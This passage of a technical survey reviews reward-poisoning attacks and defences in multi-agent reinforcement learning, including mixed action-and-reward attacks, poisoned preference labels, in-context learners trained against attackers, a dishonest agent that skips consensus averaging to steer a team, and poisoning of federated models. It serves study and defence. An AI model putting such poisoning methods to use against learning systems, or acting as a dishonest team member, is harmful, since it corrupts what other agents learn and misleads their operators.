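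| **s₃ (second step)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If both agents defect in s₁, they move to s₂ with probability 0.9 and to s₃ with probability 0.1. Any other joint action swaps these probabilities. The attacker wants both agents to defect in every state.

To keep the cost sublinear, the attacker must leave the rewards for the target almost untouched, since the agents will eventually collect them in nearly every episode. The target is then worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38 per episode. An agent that cooperates at the first step and defects at the second expects 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 from the second step alone. If altered rewards must stay in the game's normal range of 0 to 1, the most the attacker can do is cut the first reward to 0. The agent still expects more from deviating than from following the target, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the game.

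The smallest fixed change that works is to lower the reward for defecting in s₃ from 0.9 to 0.35, which makes both plans worth 0.325. But the agents reach s₃ in a tenth of all episodes even when they follow the target, so the attacker must keep changing rewards indefinitely, by an average of at least 0.055 per agent per episode. Without the limit on the range of rewards, the attacker could punish cooperation with a large negative reward, but agents that know the range could easily detect this.

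Replacing actions alone can fail in a game with a single state and a single step. Suppose both agents earn 1 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.1 if both defect, and the target is again for both to defect. The attacker can only swap one joint action for another, and none gives a lower reward than the target, so it cannot punish an agent for cooperating. It would have to make defecting look better by sometimes replacing it with a more rewarding joint action, which requires a fixed expected amount of tampering per step. Altering rewards works easily here because the attacker can cut every reward except the target's to 0.

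Both proofs assume the attacker's rule depends only on the current step, state and actions, so they don't rule out attacks that change over time, such as Ma and colleagues' attack, which uses a shrinking margin.

Liu and Lai also give conditions under which one kind of tampering is enough. Replacing actions can work if every state and step has some joint action that is worse for all the agents than the target. When any agent deviates from the target, the attacker substitutes either the target joint action or the worse one, choosing the worse one with a probability that rises with the number of agents who deviated. With two agents, that probability is 1/4 if one deviates and 1/2 if both do, so each gains by returning to the target. The proof that total tampering grows sublinearly also requires the gap between the target and the worse action at each step to exceed the sum of all later gaps.

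Altering rewards works if the target's reward is high enough for the attacker to subtract everything an agent might later gain by deviating from the target. At step h of H, the target's reward must be at least η + (H − h)Δ, where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the game and η is a small positive margin. In a ten-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards must therefore differ by less than 1/9, or about 0.11. Few long games will meet this condition, and Liu and Lai concede that their conditions may be strict.

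### The mixed attack

An attacker who can alter both actions and rewards avoids these obstacles. At every step the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker compares the action each agent has chosen with that agent's target action.
2. If they match, it passes on the action and later the true reward.
3. If they differ, it sends the target action to the environment instead.
4. It then gives that agent a reward of 0.

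The agent believes its own choice caused the 0. Since the environment receives the target joint action at every step, deviating from the target action can no longer lead to a better state, which was the problem in the two-step game. The other agents' choices also no longer matter to an agent, so the game splits into a separate learning problem for each agent, in which the target action gives its true reward and every other action gives 0.

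The attacker needs to know the target policy but nothing about the game or the learning algorithm. Liu and Lai prove that if the target policy's true reward is positive for every agent in every state and step, the attack succeeds against any agents whose regret is sublinear in every Markov game. If R(T) bounds each agent's regret, the expected loss is at most m × R(T)/R_min, where m is the number of agents and R_min is the target policy's smallest average reward. The expected cost is at most twice that.

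In the two-step game, m is 2 and R_min is 0.1. If each agent's regret were √T, the attacker's total change would be at most 40,000 after a million steps, whereas the smallest fixed change to rewards alone would total at least 55,000. After 100 million steps, these bounds are 400,000 and 5.5 million, so the guaranteed reduction takes a long time to become large.

Liu and Lai tested the attacks on V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately, over 10 million episodes of this game. The mixed attack's cost and loss grew sublinearly, while those of the two single-channel attacks grew linearly. When they changed the target to cooperating in s₁ and s₂ and defecting in s₃, which satisfies both conditions, the cost and loss of all three attacks grew sublinearly. The theorem does not extend to agents with neural networks unless someone can show that their regret is sublinear.

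An attacker may not know which policy would achieve its goal. It then first explores, overriding all the agents' actions and giving everyone a reward of 1, before running the mixed attack with the best policy it has found. If exploration takes K^(2/3) of the K episodes, or about 46,000 out of 10 million, the total amount of tampering and the shortfall in the attacker's own reward both grow as K^(2/3) when the agents use V-learning. In a simulation with three can-collecting robots, this attack did nearly as well as one given the right policy from the start.

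The measure of how much the attacker changes makes the mixed attack look easier than it is, because it counts replacing an action the same as changing a reward by 1. Taking over a robot's motors usually requires much deeper access than falsifying its score. With that access, the attacker gets the behaviour it wants from the first step, before the agents have learned anything. The false rewards only let it stop intervening later.

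### One agent's payoffs can move the whole group

An attacker who merely wants the agents to settle in the wrong place needs much less access. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, study an attacker who falsifies the payoffs that one agent observes. Their result covers strongly monotone games, where actions are continuous quantities such as output levels. Let vᵢ(x) be the slope of agent i's payoff with respect to its own action at the joint action x. The game is β-strongly monotone if, for any two joint actions x and x′,

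Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β ‖x′ − x‖²

In some games, moving the joint action in any direction changes the agents' incentives in a way that pushes it back, and the push grows at least in proportion to the distance moved. Such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and several algorithms find it even when each agent sees only its own payoff.

In Cournot competition, for example, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Yao and colleagues simulate a market where the price is 10 minus 0.05 times total output and each unit costs 1 to make. With ten firms, each produces 16.4 units at equilibrium and makes a profit of 13.4.

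The attacker shifts the victim's payoff curve sideways, so that the best output appears to be δ units lower than it is. It then lowers the curve until its peak lies on the true curve, so the attacker doesn't need to change the payoff once the victim reaches that output. With δ = 5, the victim ends up producing 7.3 units and earning 6.3. The other nine firms each expand to 17.3 units and earn 14.9, although the attacker never changed their payoffs.

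For moderate values of δ, the altered game is still strongly monotone, so any algorithm that reliably converges in such games will converge to the altered game's equilibrium instead of the original one. If the learners' distance from equilibrium shrinks as t^(−α), the total change to the victim's payoffs over T rounds grows at most as T^(1 − 2α/3). For the fastest possible rate, α = 1/4, this bound is T^(5/6).

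Faster learners are cheaper to mislead because they reach the false optimum sooner. Slower ones take smaller steps, so each false payoff moves them less. Yao and colleagues prove that MD-SCB, the fastest known algorithm for this setting, can withstand more tampering if its designer reduces the learning rate more quickly over time. Leaving out constant factors, their formulas give these figures for a million steps:

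| | Fast learners (α = 0.25) | Slow learners (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the initial distance from equilibrium that remains, without an attack | 3% | 50% |
| Total change that MD-SCB can withstand | 32,000 | 500,000 |
| Total change that is enough to mislead any algorithm of this speed | 100,000 | 630,000 |

The slow learners withstand about 16 times as much tampering but have covered only half the distance after a million steps. A designer would also need to estimate the likely tampering to choose the learning rate well. The behavior between the last two rows is an open question.

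The attacker must know the victim's payoff function, and with only one victim it has limited control over where the group ends up. In a Cournot game, an attacker who could falsify every firm's payoffs could push the equilibrium in any direction. The shift that Yao and colleagues guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of firms n grows, and their simulations with 10, 50 and 100 firms also showed smaller shifts in larger markets. These results are weak evidence that large groups are safer, because in the example's exact solution the victim's output falls by 2δn/(n + 1), which does not shrink as n grows. The simulated shifts probably shrank because a firm in a market of 100 makes only 1.8 units and cannot produce less than zero.

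### Steering a learner without altering its signals

An attacker may be unable to alter rewards, for instance because an agent computes them internally. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls the victim's peer instead. The victim receives true rewards and observations but learns to respond to the peer's altered behaviour. The size of the attack is measured by how far that behaviour departs from the peer's default policy.

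In their small example, the peer chooses a or b, and the victim chooses a, b or nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, r (between 0 and 1) for doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. The peer normally plays a, so the victim learns to play a. To make the victim do nothing, the peer has to become unpredictable. If it plays a and b equally often, matching earns 0.5 on average, so doing nothing is better by at least ε if r is at least 0.5 + ε. If r is lower, no strategy lets the peer achieve this margin. An attacker who could alter rewards without limit could make doing nothing the best choice by raising r above 1.

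Deciding whether a peer can force a given target is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects both the victim's rewards and the states the victim visits. It becomes easy if the peer cannot influence the states and the victim visits every state when following its target. In small navigation and stock-keeping simulations, Mohammadi and colleagues found attacks that needed only small changes to the peer's policy. The attacks needed larger changes, and sometimes could not be found, when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time or the victim learned less exactly. Unlike in the sublinear attacks, the change needed does not shrink as the victim learns. A victim that was still learning would go back to a if the peer went back to always playing a.

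A hostile player can also exploit the way its opponent explores. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) consider two players in a strongly monotone game who each try to minimise their own cost. Each player adds a small random nudge to its action and uses the resulting cost to estimate which direction lowers that cost. This works if the players' nudges are independent. But if player 2 receives a noisy signal of player 1's nudge and adds a multiple of that signal to its own action, player 1 attributes the effect of both movements to its own.

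Suppose, for example, that player 1 is at its best action, where a small change of its own makes no difference, and that its cost rises by 2 for each unit player 2 adds. Player 1 nudges its action up by 0.1, and player 2 copies 0.08 of that. Player 1's cost rises by 0.16. It concludes that its cost rises by 1.6 per unit of its own action, and reduces an action that was already right. All its cost measurements are true. On average its estimate of the slope is

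∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁

where J₁ is its cost, ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the slopes with respect to each player's action, c is how strongly player 2 copies the signal, and Γ measures how closely the signal follows the nudge. Making the nudges smaller does not remove the second term.

In a simulated game of sharing two resources, player 2 detected the signal 75% of the time and used c = 0.8. Player 1's use of one resource fell from 0.67 to 0.48, and its use of the other fell from 2 to 1.44. Player 2's cost fell by 1.15, and player 1's rose by about 0.8. When an equilibrium lies inside the permitted range of actions, deception can move it only if player 2's action affects player 1's cost there in a direction that the signal captures. For player 2 to benefit, player 1's actions must also affect player 2. Copying too strongly can prevent the players from converging.

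Tang and colleagues simulated three countermeasures: delaying the signal by one step, randomly flipping the sign of the nudge after the leak, and drawing a new nudge after the leak. Each brought the players back close to the true equilibrium. Flipping and redrawing the nudge both rely on the leak happening before player 1 acts. Neither will help if player 2 can observe player 1's final action in time to copy it.

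### Environments that resist reward poisoning

In some environments, an attacker must make large changes to poison the rewards even when the learner has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear problems with a single agent. In these problems, a list of features describes each state and action, and both the rewards and the next-state probabilities are linear in those features. Actions with similar features must therefore have similar rewards, so the attacker cannot change their rewards independently.

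The test computes the largest gap ε* by which altered rewards could make the target action better than every alternative in all the states that the target policy visits. The altered rewards must stay within a size limit, and the rewards for the target actions must stay unchanged, so that the attacker changes nothing once the agent complies. Standard software can solve this optimisation problem. If ε* is positive, the attacker can force the target policy on any no-regret learner with a total change to the rewards that grows sublinearly over time. Otherwise, forcing it on some ordinary learners requires a total change that grows linearly.

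Suppose a robot can move slowly or fast in either of two places, A and B, and its features describe its speed but not its place. Moving slowly earns 0.2 and moving fast earns 0.8. The attacker wants the robot to move slowly in A and fast in B. If the rewards for these two target actions stay fixed, the rewards for slow and fast are fixed in both places, so fast remains better by 0.6 in A. This makes ε* equal to −0.6, and the attacker cannot succeed without changing the rewards a lot.

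Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a model to find approximately linear features for each. Attacks produced the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted vulnerability, and failed to produce it in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted resistance. However, different training runs on the same task produced different features and sometimes different predictions. Resistance therefore depends partly on the learned features, and a prediction of resistance does not guarantee that the original task is safe.

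The theorem covers one learner, and Liu and Lai's conditions for several agents are sufficient but not exact. Part of the single-agent test still applies, because whether an agent prefers its target action while the others play theirs is a single-agent problem. If the target fails the test for even one agent, a fixed change to the rewards cannot make it a strict equilibrium while keeping the total change small. In Liu and Lai's two-step game, with rewards limited to between 0 and 1, this calculation gives a gap of 0.38 − 0.82 = −0.44. Passing the test for every agent would not be enough, because an exact test would also have to exclude other equilibria.

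## Can agents learn well from data whose rewards have been altered?

Agents can learn a nearly correct policy from altered data if the attacker can change only a small share of it and the data contains enough examples of every situation that matters. In most of the proofs, the attacker reads the whole dataset, chooses a fraction ε of the entries, and replaces them with any values it likes, so the learner has to cope with the worst possible changes.

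### A small share of the record can be all of one situation

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker changes 5% of the records for each situation. A single change moves a reward by at most 2, so each average reward moves by at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. An agent will still choose its best action if that action's average reward was more than 0.2 above any other's.

But the attacker can concentrate its changes on one situation. In a record of 100,000 entries, 5% is 5,000 changes. If a situation occurs 1,000 times, the attacker can overwrite the reward in all 1,000 entries and still have 4,000 changes left. No statistical method can then recover the true average reward for that situation, because none of its true rewards remain. A longer record does not help if the attacker can still change 5% of it.

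Any guarantee therefore depends on coverage. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) quantifies this for a single agent whose rewards depend linearly on d features of the state and action. A constant ξ measures how much data the dataset has on the least-covered combination of features. If the corrupted fraction ε exceeds ξ, the attacker can corrupt all the data on that combination, and the guarantee is vacuous. Since ξ is at most about 1/d, a problem with 100 features tolerates at most about 1% corruption, even with ideal coverage.

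### Inferring the true rewards from the attacker's aim

A defender who cannot limit the number of changes may still know what the attacker wants. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies a single agent and an attacker with no budget limit. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that makes its target policy better than every alternative by a margin ι. The size of the change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.

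An attacker this thrifty leaves traces. It stops as soon as an alternative is exactly ι behind the target, so alternatives that are further behind give it no reason to change anything. Take one state and three actions, with B as the target and a margin of 0.1:

| Action | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| B (target) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent sees only the last column. B has the highest reward there, so B must be the target if an attack took place. A's reward is exactly 0.1 lower, so the true rewards must be 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, for some unknown x ≥ 0. If the agent chose B more often than A, its expected reward would fall without limit as x grew. The policy with the best worst case is to choose A and B equally often, which earns 0.5 whatever x is. An undefended agent would choose B every time and earn 0.2, and an agent that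 knew the true rewards would earn 0.8.

With several states, the agent solves a linear program for how often it should take each action in each state. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the altered ones, so the agent can calculate a lower bound on its true performance. They cannot always guarantee that it outperforms the attacker's target policy. If it favours the suspect alternatives less than the target policy does, it does worse than the target under some possible true rewards.

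The agent also needs to know something about the margin ι. If an attack took place, an upper bound is as good as the exact value, because the agent can infer the margin from the smallest gap in the altered rewards. If it assumes too small a margin, it finds nothing suspicious and adopts the target policy. If nobody attacked, a generous upper bound makes the agent hedge unnecessarily. In the example, if the last column held the true rewards, an agent that hedged would earn 0.5 instead of 0.55. An attacker who knows the agent's assumption can choose a larger margin, although that requires larger changes to the rewards.

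The tests used small simulated environments of 4 to 18 states. In the 4-state environment, the best policy scored 0.34 on the true rewards, the defended agent scored 0.03, and the attacker's target policy scored −0.42. The figure's caption appears to swap the target policy's true and altered scores. Random noise added to the rewards after the attack weakened the defence because it hid which gaps were exactly ι, but the defended agent still did better than an undefended one.

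*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the defence as a repeated game against an attacker who adapts. The defender learns which setting to use as it plays. Over T rounds, its shortfall against the best setting grows only as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Learning an equilibrium from a corrupted record

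With two players, the learner has to find a Nash equilibrium. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply. The gap is zero at an equilibrium. Their games are also linear, but in d features of the state and both players' actions. An ordinary payoff table is the special case with one feature per entry.

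The algorithm extends an earlier method for clean data and works backwards from the last period:

1. It estimates the Q-values by robust regression, which limits the influence of records that do not fit the rest. Ordinary regression is unsafe because a single extreme value can move an average any distance.
2. It keeps a low estimate for the player who wants a high total and a high estimate for the player who wants a low total. Each includes an allowance for error, which is larger where the record is thin.
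3. It solves the game once with each set of estimates. Each player keeps the strategy from the version that is pessimistic for that player.
4. It carries the resulting values back one period and repeats.

Pessimism matters because an action that appears only a few times in the data can look excellent by chance or through tampering, and a pessimistic player avoids such an action unless the evidence for it is strong.

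However, Nika and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a Nash gap below order H × d × ε, where H is the number of periods and ε is the share of records the attacker can alter. In a table with d entries, the rarest entry makes up at most 1/d of the records. An attacker who targets only that entry can alter a share dε of its records and shift its average reward by a similar proportion. If the players then stay in that state for most of the game, they can repeat the resulting mistake each period, so the loss grows with H.

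The proof uses two games that differ only in the average reward of this one entry. The attacker makes the record of one game look like that of the other. No pair of policies is an equilibrium in both games, so every learner has at least a 1/4 chance of an error of this size in one of them. The limit does not depend on the length of the record.

Games also need better coverage than single-agent problems, even when nobody has tampered with the data. A single learner can learn from a record of the best policy. Two players also need records of what happens when either one deviates from the equilibrium, so that they can tell whether deviating would increase their reward. Data that include all of these records have *unilateral coverage*. In a one-shot game with an equilibrium without randomised play, this means one row and one column of the payoff table, while *uniform coverage* means the whole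 table. An attacker needs the same row and column to fake an equilibrium.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees are:

| What the record covers | What the attacker may change | Nash gap due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, even after the attack | Any part of a record | H²dε |
| The equilibrium and deviations by one player, even after the attack | Rewards and next states only | H²dε |
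| The equilibrium and deviations by one player, but only before the attack | Any part of a record | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
| As in the row above, if no feature vector is close to zero | Any part of a record | H²d³ε |

Each guarantee also includes an ordinary sampling error that shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. The first two results are within a factor of H of the limit. The third row describes the most realistic attacker, who can overwrite the records that show the equilibrium. There, the error due to corruption grows with the square root of the amount of corruption, so halving that error requires cutting the corruption to a quarter.

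These formulas describe how errors grow, but their guarantees would be useful for few real systems. With 10 periods, 100 features and rewards between 0 and 1, the Nash gap cannot exceed 10. Ignoring the hidden constants, the first two formulas guarantee a gap below 10 only when ε is below 0.1%. The third requires fewer than one corrupted record in 100 million, and the fourth fewer than one in 10 million. Actual errors may be much smaller than the guarantees allow, but Nika and colleagues report no experiments.

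The learner must also know ε, or at least a bound on it, unless coverage is uniform. Without this knowledge, any algorithm that succeeds on clean data can fail badly on corrupted data from some game, however small ε is. Nika and colleagues are inconsistent about the uniform case. They say that their algorithm does not need ε there because the allowance for error is zero, but also that the robust regression it uses does need ε.

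Extending such guarantees beyond linear games remains open. For single agents, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives guarantees for a wider class of models. It measures corruption by a total amount ζ instead of a share of the records. In the linear case, the error from corruption is of order dζ/n for n records, which nearly matches the best any algorithm can achieve.

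### When the rewards come from human preferences

Some datasets contain no rewards. Instead, people compare two episodes, and the learner infers rewards from their choices. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting for n agents whose interests may partly conflict. Each of the m samples contains two episodes and n labels, one for each agent's preference. An attacker may alter both the episodes and the labels in a fraction ε of the samples.

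The learner models the probability that a person prefers the first episode as 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the difference between the two episodes' total rewards. If D is 1, about 73% of the labels favour the first episode. An attacker who flips 5% of all labels can reduce this to 68%, which lowers the inferred difference from 1 to 0.76. If D is 4, about 98% of the labels favour the first episode, and the same number of flips lowers the inferred difference from 4 to 2.6. So a few false labels distort the inferred difference most when people almost always agree.

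To limit this damage, the learner estimates each agent's rewards by a trimmed fit, which leaves out the samples that fit worst. It then forms a set of plausible rewards around the estimate, calculates optimistic and pessimistic Q-values, and looks for the joint policy with the smallest estimated Nash gap. Under uniform coverage, the gap is guaranteed to be at most on the order of n × ε^(1−o(1)), almost linear in ε, plus a sampling error of order n/√m. The full theorem also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of periods, H. For 10 periods, e^H alone is about 22,000, so the near-linear rate is of little use for judging the guarantee in long games.

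Under unilateral coverage, the guarantee is of order n√ε + n/√m + n/√T₁. The last term comes from the T₁ steps the algorithm takes to search for the worst plausible rewards. This search is difficult because the learned policy must do well under every plausible reward, but the data cover only the equilibrium of the true game. Nika and colleagues do not have the exact search direction, so they approximate it from the difference between the two policies that produced the recorded episodes. The √ε dependence matches earlier results for single agents and two-player games, but nobody had shown whether it is unavoidable under this weaker coverage.

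Nobody knows how to run either procedure efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game can take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Nika and colleagues therefore aim for the weaker goal of a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal.

For example, if a traffic light at the robots' crossing lets each robot go first half the time, each earns 3.5 on average. A robot that always went would earn −2.5 on average, and one that always waited would earn 1, so neither robot gains by ignoring the light. The weaker goal lets the algorithm use a no-regret method in each period. This adds a term of order n²H/T₂ to the error, where T₂ is the number of steps the method takes. The computing time is quasi-polynomial, which is longer than polynomial but far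 shorter than exponential. The drawbacks are that the agents need a shared signal when they act, and that an agent that has seen its instruction may still gain by disobeying it.

Nika and colleagues left implementation and experiments to future work. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), which covers the single-agent version, includes only preliminary simulations in a large grid world.

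### Training a learner against attackers

Researchers have run more extensive experiments on another kind of single learner, the in-context learner. This is a neural network that trains on many tasks and then handles a new one by using its own recent actions and rewards as input, without further changes to its weights. False rewards normally cannot affect an agent after training, but they can affect an in-context learner because it uses rewards to choose its actions.

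*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026; preprint 2025) trains such a network alongside a population of attackers. Each attacker learns to alter rewards in one task so that the network earns as little as possible. The network learns to predict the best action from the altered history, using correct answers supplied during training.

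In the simplest test, the network chose among five options for 500 steps while an attacker altered 40% of the rewards. The table gives each method's total shortfall in true reward compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better:

| Method | Attacker trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
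| Same network without that training | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Standard method with trimmed averages | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |

The training helped greatly against learned attacks but not against random ones, where every other method in the table did at least slightly better. Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the network's experience of similar tasks, which makes implausible rewards easy to disregard. The benefit may therefore shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

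Performance also depends on which attackers the network is trained against. The shortfall of a network trained only on simpler attackers rose to 88.1 when the attacker adapted to the network's behaviour. Training on adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised the shortfall without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

The evidence from larger tasks is less clear. In a grid world with two goals, the trained network earned a reward of 242 under attack and a conventional policy-gradient method earned 237, a difference within the margin of error. Without an attack, the training reduced the network's reward from 307 to 267. In a 3D navigation task with small camera images, the trained network earned 105 under attack, compared with 84 for a conventional learner. Sasnauskas and colleagues do not prove that the training converges, so these results do not guarantee that it will work against an untested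 attacker.

### How robust learning fits with successful attacks

The proofs that an attacker can make agents learn any policy are compatible with these guarantees because the two sets of results assume attackers with different powers. The attacker in Wu and colleagues' dominant-strategy attack may edit every reward in the record, while the robust algorithms rely on most of the record being unaltered.

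Even when the attacker stays within its share, the guarantees limit how much the agents can lose, but they don't determine which policy the agents learn. In the four-payoff game with rewards between −10 and 10, an attacker could make agents that use averages adopt (2, 2) by editing 20 of 400 records. Here ε is 5%, d is 4 and the reward range is 20, so the possible error is about 0.05 × 4 × 20 = 4 points, leaving out constants. The Nash gap at (2, 2) is only 2, since each agent could gain 1 by switching, so a learner could meet a guarantee of this size and still settle on (2, 2). If the attacker could edit only 20 of 40,000 records, the same calculation would give 0.04, and a learner that met the guarantee could not settle on (2, 2).

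Live learning is similarly puzzling because the attacks of Ma and colleagues and of Liu and Lai can steer learners while altering a shrinking share of their rewards, yet other work proves that players' losses grow only gradually with the amount of corruption. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) gives such guarantees for games with two or more players. In two-player zero-sum games, it guarantees that regret barely grows over time when everyone is honest and is at most about √T after T rounds in the worst case. According to *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), regret must grow in proportion to the corruption of a player's own payoffs, but an opponent's departures from the agreed algorithm need only add their square root. Ignoring constants, 10,000 units of payoff corruption could add 10,000 to a player's regret, while 10,000 units of departure by an opponent could add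 about 100.

The attacks need different amounts of tampering because the players see different feedback. In these two papers, each player learns after every round what all its actions would have earned, so an attacker who wants to hide a better action must falsify that action's payoff in every round, even when nobody chooses it. The attacks that need less tampering work on agents that see only the reward for the action they took, so the attacker can stop falsifying rewards once the agents comply.

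## What happens when agents share their estimates with a dishonest participant?

If agents learn by averaging their estimates with one another, a single dishonest participant can make the whole team pursue that participant's goal. It only has to keep sending its own estimates while ignoring the ones it receives, without altering anyone else's rewards or observations. Several defences limit the damage. One recent method recovers exactly what the agents would have learned without an attack, but only if every agent is honest and the attacker corrupts the links between them.

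### Estimating a team reward that nobody sees

Agents can cooperate even if each sees only its own reward. Suppose the two delivery robots belong to different companies, which keep their earnings private but have agreed to maximise their average. Each robot must estimate that average without seeing the other's rewards. In *consensus-based actor-critic learning*, agents do this by exchanging the parameters of their estimates during training, whereas trained agents usually exchange messages about the current situation.

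Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study a version in which every agent observes the full state and the joint action but only its own reward. Agent i keeps three sets of parameters: θᵢ for its policy (the actor), vᵢ for its estimate V of the team's value in each state (the critic), and λᵢ for its estimate r̄ of the team's average reward. At each step, it does the following:

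1. It corrects its reward estimate towards its own reward rᵢ:
 λ̃ᵢ = λᵢ + α [rᵢ − r̄(s, a; λᵢ)] ∇r̄(s, a; λᵢ)
2. It corrects its value estimate, again using its own reward:
 ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α [rᵢ + γV(s′; vᵢ) − V(s; vᵢ)] ∇V(s; vᵢ)
3. It updates its policy, this time using the estimated team reward:
 θᵢ ← θᵢ + α_θ [r̄(s, a; λᵢ) + γV(s′; vᵢ) − V(s; vᵢ)] ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | s)
4. It sends λ̃ᵢ and ṽᵢ to its neighbours and replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of theirs and its own:
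 λᵢ ← Σ cᵢⱼ λ̃ⱼ and vᵢ ← Σ cᵢⱼ ṽⱼ

Here α and α_θ are step sizes, ∇ shows how an output changes as each parameter increases, and each agent's weights cᵢⱼ sum to 1. When the joint action turns out better for the team than expected, the bracket in step 3 is positive and the agent makes its own part of that action more likely.

Suppose robot 1 earns 5 and robot 2 earns 2 whenever robot 1 crosses first, and both correctly estimate the average at 3.5. With α = 0.1, robot 1's private reward raises its estimate to 3.65, and robot 2's lowers its estimate to 3.35. These changes are equal and opposite, so averaging the estimates brings both back to 3.5.

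### One agent that does not listen

In Figura and colleagues' work, the attacker is a team member that skips the averaging in step 4. It can learn from its true reward or from one it has made up, so it can choose the goal the team will pursue.

A dishonest agent that never updates its estimate can pull honest agents toward its value through averaging alone. Suppose two honest agents start with estimates of 0, a dishonest agent always reports 10, and each honest agent averages all three values in every round. The honest estimates become (0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.3, then (3.3 + 3.3 + 10)/3 = 5.6, then 7.0, and they approach 10. If the third agent had averaged too, all three would have stopped at 3.3. Adding honest agents slows this drift but doesn't stop it. With 99 honest agents and equal weights, the gap between the honest estimates and the dishonest one shrinks by 1% per round, so it halves about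 every 69 rounds.

Honest agents also keep correcting their estimates towards their own rewards. If the two honest agents' true reward is 0 and they move their estimates 10% of the way towards it before each round of averaging, they settle at 8.3 instead of 10. With corrections of 1%, they settle at 9.8. Convergence proofs for this kind of learning require step sizes that shrink towards zero, so the honest agents' own rewards eventually have almost no effect on their estimates.

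Figura and colleagues prove this in three steps for a fixed joint policy:

1. All the estimates stay bounded.
2. The dishonest agent's estimates converge to what it would learn alone from its own reward, because nothing from the other agents enters its updates.
3. The disagreement between agents shrinks to zero, because averaging keeps removing part of it while the learning steps that create it become ever smaller.

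Every honest agent therefore ends up with the dishonest agent's estimates. Policies change more slowly than estimates, so the honest agents improve their policies using estimates that already reflect the wrong reward. The joint policy settles at a local maximum of the dishonest agent's objective, apart from errors in approximating rewards and values. The proof covers linear estimates, a network that is connected on average, and one dishonest agent that sends the same values to all its neighbours.

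In a simulation, five agents on a 6 × 6 grid each had to reach their own target cell without colliding. They used neural networks, which the proof does not cover, and trained for 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. All five reached their targets without an attack, but when one agent was dishonest, only that agent did. The honest agents could do little to increase the dishonest agent's reward except keep out of its way, so the false estimates gave them almost no reason to approach their own targets. This is a single small example, but it shows that a dishonest agent can ruin the team's result just by pursuing its own reward, without a destructive goal.

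### Poisoning a shared model through a coordinator

In *federated reinforcement learning*, each agent trains on its own copy of the same task and sends its updated model to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the models and sends the result back to every agent as the starting point for the next round. The raw data stays with the agents, which makes the approach attractive for uses such as clinical decision support. Since the agents' actions do not affect one another, an attacker can harm the others only through the shared model.

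Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, falsify the rewards of one agent, which otherwise trains as instructed. In each local training step, the attacker replaces the agent's list of rewards R with

R − ε ∇J / ‖∇J‖

where J is the agent's training objective, ∇J shows how J changes with each reward, and ε is the attack budget. The list therefore moves by a distance of ε in the direction that lowers J fastest. Spread evenly over 300 rewards, a budget of 1 changes each by about 0.06 and a budget of 100 changes each by about 5.8. The budget applies afresh to every local training step.

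If the agent uses a critic, the attacker trains two. It sends the coordinator a public critic trained on the false rewards. It keeps a private critic trained on the true rewards and uses it to work out which false rewards will do the most harm. The coordinator's model overwrites the public critic every round, but the private critic keeps improving across rounds.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making simulated robots walk. Training lasted 200 rounds of five local steps, and they averaged the results over five random seeds. With a budget of 1, one attacker could noticeably harm teams of up to three or four agents, depending on the task. With a budget of 100, it could harm a team of 100. On the cart-pole task, the attack succeeded in teams of 4 to 100 agents when the proportion of attackers stayed fixed, starting with one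 attacker in a team of four. Random changes of limited size did much less damage. The attack could also push the shared model towards an action chosen by the attacker.

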